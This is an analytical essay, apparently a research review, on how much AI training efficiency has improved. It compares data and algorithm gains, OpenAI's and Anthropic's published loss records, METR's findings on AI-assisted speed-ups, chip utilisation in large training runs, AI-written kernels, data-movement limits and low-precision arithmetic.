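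The compute gains from data and models overlap. If they were independent, changing both would give 12.0 × 3.7, or 44×, but the measured joint gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. A simple sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Patel and Han took this as a sign that the gains are mostly independent, which may be true for scores but not for compute.

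Some of the data gain may come from how well the dataset matches the test. Models trained on The Pile, which mixes web pages with scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. That makes sense if the benchmarks reward English web prose and general knowledge. A programming test would probably have ranked the datasets differently.

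Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to large models. Junk takes up capacity that a small model could have used for something useful, but a large model can absorb the junk and still learn the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to train on the same pages many times, and models learn less from repeated text than from fresh text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. But a large 2024 study of datasets, which Gundlach and colleagues discuss, compared models at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP and still found a tenfold gain for its best dataset, although most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

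The role of model research may be understated too. Many changes to model design do little for efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP but stop a huge training run from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Patel and Han think this was the main contribution of model research, more than saving FLOP. Beren Millidge (2026), in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, likewise calls it naive to see the field as a search for tweaks that lower loss slightly.

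The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because neither could measure the main gains the other found. Gundlach and colleagues held data fixed, so their results could not include gains from better data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and found the best split between parameters and tokens for every combination they tested, so their results could not include gains from the switch from LSTMs or from Chinchilla rebalancing.

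### A race with the data held fixed

A public competition shows the effect of recent algorithms more clearly. Since 2024, entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun have raced to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. They all use eight H100 chips. Every record comes with its code and training curve, so nobody has to guess how much compute it used.

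The FLOP needed for this task fell about 30-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and the records of early 2026, or 1.6× a year. Architecture changes contributed most, and nearly all the time saved during the contest came from using fewer FLOP rather than from higher utilisation. However, entrants optimise for one model size and one target, and some of their tricks probably won't work in larger models. The contest also can't show whether an improvement would help more with a thousand times the compute.

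Attempts to reproduce GPT-2 give a rough idea of what data would add. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, with fewer than 30 billion training tokens, compared with probably about 100 billion for the original. For the smallest GPT-2, the reduction was around tenfold. Multiplying the speedrun's 30× by 10 gives 300× over seven years, or about 2.2× a year.

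Better text accounts for only part of that tenfold saving. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset about ten times over, and it split compute between parameters and tokens less well than developers do now. Per token, the newer text is perhaps 2× to 4× better. The rest of the saving came from collecting more text, repeating it less and choosing the right amount, which could reasonably be called either data or algorithms. HellaSwag may also favour the newer dataset, which consists of educational web pages.

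### How much did Transformers themselves improve?

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that core learning algorithms have improved by less than 10× since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and finding the right settings for it. He attributes up to 3× to mixture of experts, less than 1.5× to a few refinements that Gundlach and colleagues covered, and 2× to everything they missed. Together, these gains come to about 30% a year, close to Patel and Han's 24% for model recipes. Byrnes's estimate excludes methods that make it practical to process long documents and post-training methods such as reinforcement learning, which may matter more but are hard to express as a saving in compute.

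As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, Karpathy's more recent project, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. Byrnes splits this roughly 600-fold drop into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the hardware and 8× from data. Because Byrnes chose the factors to multiply to the right total, the exercise shows only that the view is consistent with the evidence.

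Commenters objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six of the more than forty changes in use. DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2, another Chinese model, use many methods the study did not cover, including Muon, a newer optimiser that one critic credited with a gain of about 2×. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, partly agreed and raised the estimate from 3–5× to 10×. A co-author of the study replied that it only covered the period up to 2023, before most of those methods came into use.

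The same discussion shows how hard it is to separate algorithms from data. One critic noted that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, reached a given HellaSwag score with about a tenth of the compute that two openly documented models from 2023 needed. Nothing in Gopher's published design obviously explained this, so the critic credited unpublished algorithmic skill. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Public information isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

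Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the fullest case that the gains came mostly from data. Its main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes almost all the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the benchmark tasks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and exam-style questions. The labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay experts to write examples and solutions, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from leading AI developers.

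The Qwen3 example is weaker than it looks because training on the bigger dataset also took more compute. Millidge called the evidence anecdotal and proposed training both old and new architectures on both old and new datasets, much as Patel and Han later did. Their result supports Millidge's view that better data helped more than most algorithmic changes, but the gap was smaller than Millidge's phrase "utterly dwarfed" suggests.

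One reply to Millidge's essay points out that the 22,000× gain Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is measured by loss on general text. Training on exam questions and worked solutions does little to help a model predict an ordinary web page, so such data can't explain much of that gain, though it can raise benchmark scores a great deal. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using different measures. Scale-dependent algorithms explain most of the fall in loss since 2012, while data probably explains more than half of the benchmark gains since 2019.

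Epoch AI gives weight to both explanations but doubts that they fully account for the gains. Some studies found very fast progress even after excluding distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, which counts against the data explanation. Capabilities also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain.

### What each account leaves to gain

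If scale-dependent algorithms produced most of the gain, developers already have it, since every leading company uses Transformers and knows how to balance parameters against data. Further gains of that size would require another change whose benefit grows with scale, and the two or three examples since 2012 are too few to predict the next. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader concluded that a third such change could transform the field, and another that software progress would be disappointing without one. Both conclusions are compatible with the data. Such a change would also be easy to miss, because it might look useless in a small experiment. If compute stopped growing, it would be harder to find and less valuable.

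Refinements to the Transformer improved efficiency by about 1.2× to 1.6× a year in these small-scale studies. If that rate continues, the gains will compound to between 2.5× and 10× over five years.

The outlook for data depends on its source. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive must eventually stop helping. Expert-written examples and synthetic data have no such limit, but experts are expensive, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can replace fresh human text without making models worse. They also report a more optimistic point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says that much of the past work on datasets consisted of training models on different versions and keeping whichever worked best, and that automated researchers could do this on a much larger scale.

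## Are the gains slowing down or speeding up?

If training methods were close to the best possible, researchers would find smaller improvements each year and put more people, experiments and chips into each one. Pretraining loss would also flatten as it approached its floor. But loss flattens even when progress is steady, so flattening alone doesn't show that progress is slowing. In the formula L = L₀ + aC^(−b), where C now stands for effective compute and b is 0.18, if C grows tenfold every year, a reducible loss of 0.10 falls by 0.034 in the first year, 0.022 in the second and 0.015 in the third. For loss to fall in a straight line, effective compute has to grow at an ever faster rate. OpenAI's loss curve bent downwards in 2026, which requires the growth rate to rise even more quickly.

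### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki published the record on 22 November 2026, as a step towards shared safety limits. It gives the losses of OpenAI's base models, which have only been pretrained, on a fixed held-out sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then changed very little for a long time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.902 for o3 and 0.876 for the larger GPT-4.5. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. These losses correspond to a typical probability on the correct token of 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

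Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

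In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took the record as confirmation of that claim, which seems right. He also wished for a version of OpenAI's chart with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. With dates, a lower loss could mean that OpenAI used more compute, got more from each FLOP, or both. Separating the two would require the training compute of every model and, ideally, the losses of small models trained with each generation's methods on equal compute budgets.

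The loss formula at least shows what the two slopes imply for effective compute, which combines both causes. If loss falls by s in a year, then

yearly growth factor of effective compute ≈ e^(s / (b(L − L₀)))

The floor L₀ for OpenAI's code is unknown, so the table covers three values. It uses b = 0.18, taken from ordinary text, and a typical loss of 0.91 before the break and 0.82 after it.

| Assumed floor | Growth per year, 2022–2025 | Growth per year, since February 2026 |
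|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1× | 2.9× |
| 0.5 | 1.3× | 15× |
| 0.65 | 1.6× | 160× |

The earlier period looks slow whatever the floor. Frontier training compute was growing roughly 4× a year and software was adding perhaps another 3× to 6×, for a combined 12× to 24× a year. Very little of that growth went into lowering OpenAI's loss. The later period's pace could be anything from slow to extremely fast, depending on the floor, and would be normal with a floor of 0.5.

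### Two years of stored research

OpenAI had other priorities during the flat stretch. The research firm SemiAnalysis says the company built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. If a developer uses an efficiency gain to reach the same loss for less money, the gain doesn't appear in a loss record. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all its progress over that period came from post-training and reasoning.

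In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) uses this history to offer the main rival explanation. On this account, OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining for two years and failed. Around March 2026 it finished a model internally named Spud, which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems fixed, OpenAI could then do a series of larger runs on chips it hadn't been able to use for pretraining before. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, which fits within the five to six months that gw puts between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

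If gw is right, the sevenfold figure is high mostly because loss was falling unusually slowly in the earlier period. Over the whole record, loss fell from 0.99 to 0.761 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year, and the 2026 pace is less than three times that. Some of the recent fall would also be a one-off. But gw's account doesn't separate compute from efficiency either, because it includes large amounts of both.

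### Could the bend be a measurement error?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

A change of tokeniser may make the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was. OpenAI switched to a new tokeniser with GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published figures correct for this. A tokeniser that splits text into fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokeniser used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old scale. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused the fall that began in 2026.

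Ord's other objection is to the use of code. Developers now train their models on more of it, so newer models might have improved more at code than at text in general. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this on 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which makes the objection look minor. But the correlation was sometimes weaker between individual datasets, and OpenAI's figures all come from a single codebase.

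Loss also depends on training details that have little to do with how good the final model is. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has pointed out several, including how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining and whether the test data has the same format as the training data. Such details could shift one or two points on the curve, but it would be quite a coincidence if they produced the fall of about 0.14 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

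### Anthropic's curve

A second company's record appeared on 4 December 2026. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. (Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper.) 机器之心 read these values off the chart:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
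| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year, roughly double, between Mythos Preview and the unreleased model. The later rate may be too high, because the earlier models are dated by release and the last one hasn't been released. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss probably also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, which is what one would expect if OpenAI had a backlog to clear and Anthropic didn't.

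The two companies tested on different text, so comparing Anthropic's 0.225 with OpenAI's 0.732 doesn't show whose model predicts better. Comparing percentage falls doesn't work either, because each dataset has its own lower limit.

Anthropic did release one fact about compute, from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that moved the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which now account for most of the growth in capability. The figure makes it harder to credit Anthropic's progress to very large training runs, but calculating a rate of efficiency improvement would also require the compute used for earlier models.

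### A different break in capability

Neither Epoch AI's Capabilities Index nor a similar index from METR shows a matching acceleration in February 2026, although lower loss should make models more capable. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, they suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, as when reasoning at length. OpenAI could have improved this ability while loss stayed flat, then lowered loss instead, with benchmark scores rising steadily throughout.

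Individual models fit this idea. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the index, while o3 scored 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. It is also possible that capability did accelerate and the indices didn't capture it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

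METR found a speed-up at Anthropic in an assessment from 5 November 2026 that drew on internal data. Tom Davidson of Forethought summarises the findings in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Progress became roughly twice as fast, METR guesses that AI assistance was the main reason, and growth in training compute did not speed up. If capability grew faster but training compute didn't, Anthropic must have been getting more out of each FLOP. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

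*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the published graph and finds that the size of the speed-up depends on what one assumes about Mythos, a new and larger family of models. METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year. If Mythos brought a one-time jump, the slope afterwards is only 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. dprkay guesses that the speed-up is about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and about 2 times by the end of the period, but the error bars are wide enough that the whole effect could be noise.

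nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), has a simpler explanation. Capability growth at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic had no speed-up then, but had one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company therefore accelerated once, and the frontier as a whole is not moving at four times its old pace. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So why not put both down to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic simply adopted later?

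Work by Epoch AI gives this some support. Around the time reasoning models arrived, capabilities accelerated on every measure except WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Developers had done little reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind.

nostalgebraist's explanation can cover the capability scores but not OpenAI's loss record, which leaves out reinforcement learning. AI assistance is also a poor fit for the start of the loss break. dprkay guesses that research on pretraining takes three to six months longer to show up than research on post-training. The ideas behind the early 2026 models must therefore date mostly from 2025 or before, when agents could do less. AI may well have contributed more to the models that followed.

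### Is each gain taking more effort?

Progress can speed up even near a ceiling if research effort is growing faster still, and effort has grown a lot. dprkay cites an OpenAI report on research acceleration in which the top tenth of researchers by AI use doubled their use in about five weeks of summer 2026, to at least $7,500 a day per person. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay sees room for only a few more doublings. Hiring also adds to research effort. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor in the speed-up.

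Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview put the productivity gain from AI at around 4×, but advised treating this self-reported figure with great caution. If AI had in effect quadrupled research labour but progress had only doubled, each unit of labour would be producing half as much progress as before. That could mean good ideas are getting harder to find. But research also needs chips for experiments, and quadrupling the labour without quadrupling the chips would have much the same effect.

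Davidson leans towards the opposite view, that the returns to research effort turned out a bit higher than expected. METR judged that non-AI factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which Davidson takes to mean that progress had become somewhat easier to make. The assessment also counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that more research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too, but not against a milder view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

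### What this implies about a ceiling

Pretraining had not reached its limit at the end of 2025, though OpenAI's record up to then could have suggested it had. Progress resumed within months, and loss fell further in a year than it had in the previous three. A flat period is weak evidence of a limit unless the developer was trying hard to lower loss, and OpenAI apparently spent much of that period working on other things or failing to lower loss for practical reasons.

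A fast fall in loss is also weak evidence that the floor is far away. The unreleased model has 0.23 of reducible loss left if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5, but only 0.08 if the floor is 0.65. In its post, OpenAI predicts further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 and, as overfeed.news reports, says that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. At the rate METR measured, loss would fall from the unreleased model's level to the 0.68 to 0.70 range in two to four months.

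The rival explanations imply different outcomes for 2027. If OpenAI was mainly working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. A speed-up from reinforcement learning may also fade if, as dprkay suspects, its share of training compute is already too high to double again. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, loss should keep falling quickly at both companies without faster growth in training compute. Testing that last possibility will require the companies to publish the compute behind each point on their curves.

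## How much of a chip's speed do training runs waste?

Most large training runs with published figures use between 20% and 50% of their chips' rated speed. Eliminating all the waste would therefore let them do the same arithmetic 2 to 5 times as fast, and the gain would come only once. Software efficiency has no such obvious limit, because better algorithms reduce the arithmetic a model needs.

### One run, worked through

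The formula for model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip)

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives the numbers needed to calculate utilisation over a whole training run. Beam is a mixture of experts with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, each with a rated speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Training needed 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At their rated speed, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so utilisation was about 13%.

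Reflection's headline utilisation figure of 21% covers only steady running. Slow periods after restarts brought the average down to 18%, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into training steps that Reflection kept. Multiplying those two gives 14%, close to the 13% above. Published utilisation figures often leave out interruptions, so they overstate the share of paid chip time that contributes to the final model.

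### What developers report

Google's PaLM reached 46% of its chips' peak speed in 2022, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model reached 38 to 43% in 2024. Both are dense models, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Some recent dense runs do about as well. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which covers a family of Romanian models, reports about 51% for models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters on four H100s. The same chips reached only 12.4% on a model with 160 million parameters, which was too small to use them fully. But *Mecellem Models* (2026), which covers Turkish legal models, reports only 19 to 21% for dense models on as many as 400 H100s.

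MFU also depends on which maximum speed is used as the denominator. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an MFU of 57%, measured against "achievable" speed. Its chips ran at 449 trillion FLOP/s, which is 45% of the 989 trillion in the H100's specification.

Mixtures of experts usually use a smaller share of a chip's rated speed than the best dense runs. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) measured 31 to 40% across eight configurations. These were the best rates they observed, and they sent tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work evenly. With learned routing, throughput was about 1% lower in one configuration and 9% lower in another. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 857 trillion FLOP/s per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200, or 34% of the chip's 16-bit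 rating.

| Run | Model | Chips | MFU against 16-bit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | Dense, 540 billion | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Dense, 405 billion | Up to 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| Neurograf v1 | Dense, 1.5 and 3.2 billion | 4 H100 | 51% |
| Alignment Pretraining | Dense, 6.9 billion | 256 GH200 | 45% |
| Mecellem | Dense, 1.7 and 4 billion | Up to 400 H100 | 19–21% |
| Tao and colleagues | Mixture of experts, 13 billion to 2.4 trillion | 16–512 B300 | 31–40% |
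| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia's test | Mixture of experts, 685 billion | 256 GB200 | 34% |
| Beam, steady running | Mixture of experts, 501 billion | 6,144 GB300 | 21% |

Reported MFU can overstate how much of a chip's speed a low-precision run uses, because some papers calculate it from the chip's 16-bit rating. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this even when most of the arithmetic uses 4-bit numbers, and Tao and colleagues do the same for 8-bit. Using the 16-bit rating throughout makes runs comparable with one another. But according to *LatentMoE* (2026), a GB200 can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 4 bits, four times its 16-bit rating. A 4-bit run with a reported MFU of 40% could therefore be using as little as 10% of the chip's 4-bit speed.

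Utilisation also tends to fall in later stages of training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% in the main stage, 14% when training on long texts, 8% in a later stage and less than 10% in post-training. Beam's utilisation fell to 7.7% on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, partly because Reflection's count leaves out attention, which takes up much more of the work in long texts. In Nvidia's tests on Qwen3-235B, by contrast, lengthening the texts from 4,000 to 131,000 tokens raised measured FLOP/s by 18%, even though the chips processed only a quarter as many tokens per second.

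### Where the time goes

Only large matrix multiplications run near a chip's rated speed. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time in the largest Llama 3 model but less than half in DeepSeek-V3. Much of the rest goes to operations like normalisation, which do little arithmetic per byte and have to wait for memory. The usual monitoring tools can miss this because, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out, a chip doing memory-bound work can look busy while its MFU drops. A mixture-of-experts model also has to sort tokens by expert, which adds about 9% to the time per layer, and many of its experts are too small to use a chip fully.

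Communication between chips can take up even more time. DeepSeek-V3's experts sit on many different machines, and Nvidia estimates that sending tokens to them and back can take up to 60% of training time without careful optimisation. Developers can try to hide this delay by doing arithmetic while the data is travelling. Tao and colleagues calculated that hiding all of this traffic would raise their throughput by at most 17%, but they gained only 1% when they tried it, because the two kinds of work competed for the same parts of the chip. Communication took 99% longer and matrix multiplication took 20% longer.

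Developers also split a model's layers into stages on different chips. Some stages are idle at the start and end of each training step because small batches of data pass through them in order. In the simplest schedule, with p stages and m batches, the idle share of time is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1). With four stages and 12 batches, chips are idle 3/15, or 20%, of the time, in line with the 15 to 25% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives for four stages.

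Some of the lost time comes from saving memory. The backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass, and when these don't fit in memory, the chips discard and recalculate them. In one test by Tao and colleagues, doing this for every layer cut peak memory use by a quarter and throughput by 21%. MFU excludes the repeated arithmetic because the model itself doesn't require it.

Training runs also lose time to failures. Beam's pretraining restarted 103 times, about once every five hours. After a restart, the run took a median of 9.7 minutes to reach its first training step and another 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered. Reflection fixed many of the causes before the last fifth of the training steps, and the share of time spent on useful steps rose from 73% to 92%. A steady-state MFU figure would not show this 26% gain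 in throughput.

Reinforcement learning adds another kind of waiting, because the model can't learn from an attempt until it has finished writing it. Beam's reinforcement learning used 3.9 to 5.4 chips to generate text for every chip that trained, so about 80% to 84% of the chips were doing generation, which is usually memory-bound. The training chips didn't have to wait for every attempt to finish, but they still needed a steady supply of finished ones. Reflection doesn't report how long they spent waiting. That missing figure matters more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute.

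### Why faster arithmetic brings the waste back

When Nvidia switched DeepSeek-V3 from 16-bit to mostly 8-bit arithmetic on the GB200, throughput rose from 857 to 1,048 trillion FLOP/s. The chip's rated speed doubles at 8 bits, but training became only 22% faster, so utilisation fell from 34% of the 16-bit rating to 21% of the 8-bit rating. This implies that arithmetic had taken only about 36% of the time, which is plausible for a model that spends less than half its time on matrix multiplication. Once the arithmetic was faster, the ordinary processor that issues instructions to the AI chip became a new bottleneck because it couldn't issue them fast enough.

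But utilisation doesn't have to fall with every new chip. The same model reached 368 trillion FLOP/s on H100s at 8 bits, about 19% of their 8-bit rating, so the GB200 was 2.8 times as fast and ran at a slightly higher share of its rating. The main reason is that a GB200 system connects 72 chips by fast links, compared with eight for the H100, which keeps most of the traffic between experts off the slower connections. Chipmakers can preserve utilisation, but only if memory and networks improve about as fast as arithmetic.

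### How much is left to gain?

Software changes can speed up training by at most a factor of 1/u, where u is utilisation, unless they reduce the required arithmetic or change the precision. The limit is 2.5× for a run at 40% and 4.8× for one at 21%. Realistic gains are smaller, since chips fall short of their rated speed even on large matrix multiplications. A developer at 21% could perhaps double its throughput by matching the best large runs, while one already at 40% has much less to gain.

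Historical evidence also suggests small gains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, improvements other than reducing the FLOP count made training only about 1.1× faster between 2024 and 2026. But the contest started from code that was already well tuned, so it is weak evidence about earlier progress.

A comparison over a longer period gives a larger figure. Training the largest GPT-2 cost up to about $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy's 2024 replication cost $672. If hardware became 11 times cheaper per FLOP and the replication needed a third of the FLOP, the cost should have been about $1,515. The remaining factor of 2.25 would come from better utilisation and other system improvements. However, the 11× relies on the H100's rating with sparsity, which is twice its dense rating. Correcting this doubles the remaining factor to about 4.5. The FLOP count for GPT-2 could also be wrong by a factor of three in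 either direction, so the comparison mainly shows that the gain was probably well below 20×.

Byrnes originally suggested that system improvements could give a gain of up to 20×. A critic replied that the utilisation of large runs had varied by less than a factor of two in six years. Years of tuning on a fixed set of chips might well make a careless first version 20 times as fast. But developers keep moving to faster chips and larger clusters, and much of their tuning only stops utilisation from falling. The critic's figure is the better guide to remaining headroom, because leading developers don't start from careless code.

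### Kernels written by AI

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Writing a fast one takes rare skills, and AI systems now do it well. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23% on average, but this reduced total training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for about 5% of that time.

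Much larger speedups usually come from comparisons with weaker baselines. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports AI-written kernels 1.2 to 17 times as fast as standard PyTorch code, but describes them as competitive with kernels written by experts. Gains can be small when an earlier AI system has already optimized the same kernel. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the running time of a kernel for protein-structure prediction to 1,114 microseconds, 4% less than an earlier AI system's 1,161.

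In *ForgeTrain*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write complete training programs for seven combinations of model and chip. These programs achieved a relative MFU gain of 4.7 to 33.2% over the established general-purpose software. The main AI-written kernels only matched the best existing ones, so most of the improvement probably came from tailoring the surrounding code to one model and one chip. The long training runs that checked the results used models of up to 1 billion parameters, and the gains may differ for frontier models.

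Even a 33% gain would only raise utilisation from, say, 30% to 40%. The bigger benefit may be faster development. KernelEvolve cut development time from weeks to hours, which would help developers recover utilisation sooner after each change of chip or model design.

### Data movement and the largest possible run

Utilisation should eventually fall as training runs grow. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how far developers could scale a run that has to finish in three months. Using more chips gives each chip a smaller piece of each matrix multiplication. The arithmetic in a piece grows with its volume and the data it exchanges grows with its surface, so chips with smaller pieces spend a larger share of their time on communication. Developers could keep the pieces large by processing more text in each training step, but beyond a certain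 batch size the extra text adds little to what the model learns.

For dense models on H100s, they found that utilisation starts to drop substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A training run of that size would need about six million H100s at 40% utilisation, and is 200 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below. Current clusters are far from this point. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) increased the number of processors they used on the Aurora supercomputer 32-fold, to 12,288, and kept about 90% of the ideal speedup.

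Latency, the minimum delay for any operation however little data it involves, sets a harder limit that adding chips can't raise. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 blocks of layers, each needing four matrix multiplications in sequence, with a delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication. A training step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows about 2.2 billion steps in three months. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that can be trained in that time has about 440 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

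Both limits are rough, because they depend on the square of several uncertain quantities. If the useful batch size grows faster with scale, as DeepSeek's experiments suggest, the point where utilisation drops moves from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cutting all delays tenfold and connecting every chip at the speed of the links within a single machine would instead move it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Either hardware change alone would move it much less.

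The model also leaves out hardware failures. If Beam's restart rate grew in proportion to the number of chips, a run on six million chips would restart every 17 seconds, so developers would need ways to replace failed chips without stopping the whole run.

These limits would matter less if the supply of chips stopped growing, because developers could then make runs larger only by training for longer or using their chips better. Training for longer also raises the limits, which grow with the square of a run's duration. A year-long run could be 16 times as large as a three-month run before reaching them.

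## How far can numerical precision be cut?

Lower precision raises a chip's rated speed, whereas better utilisation only brings a training run closer to that speed. Developers have already cut precision from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and in some cases 4, so there isn't much room left before the obvious limit of one bit.

### What the bits store

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit stores the sign, the exponent bits store the number's rough size, and the mantissa bits store its digits. More exponent bits widen the range a format can represent, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring values. The 4-bit format on current Nvidia chips has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so it can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

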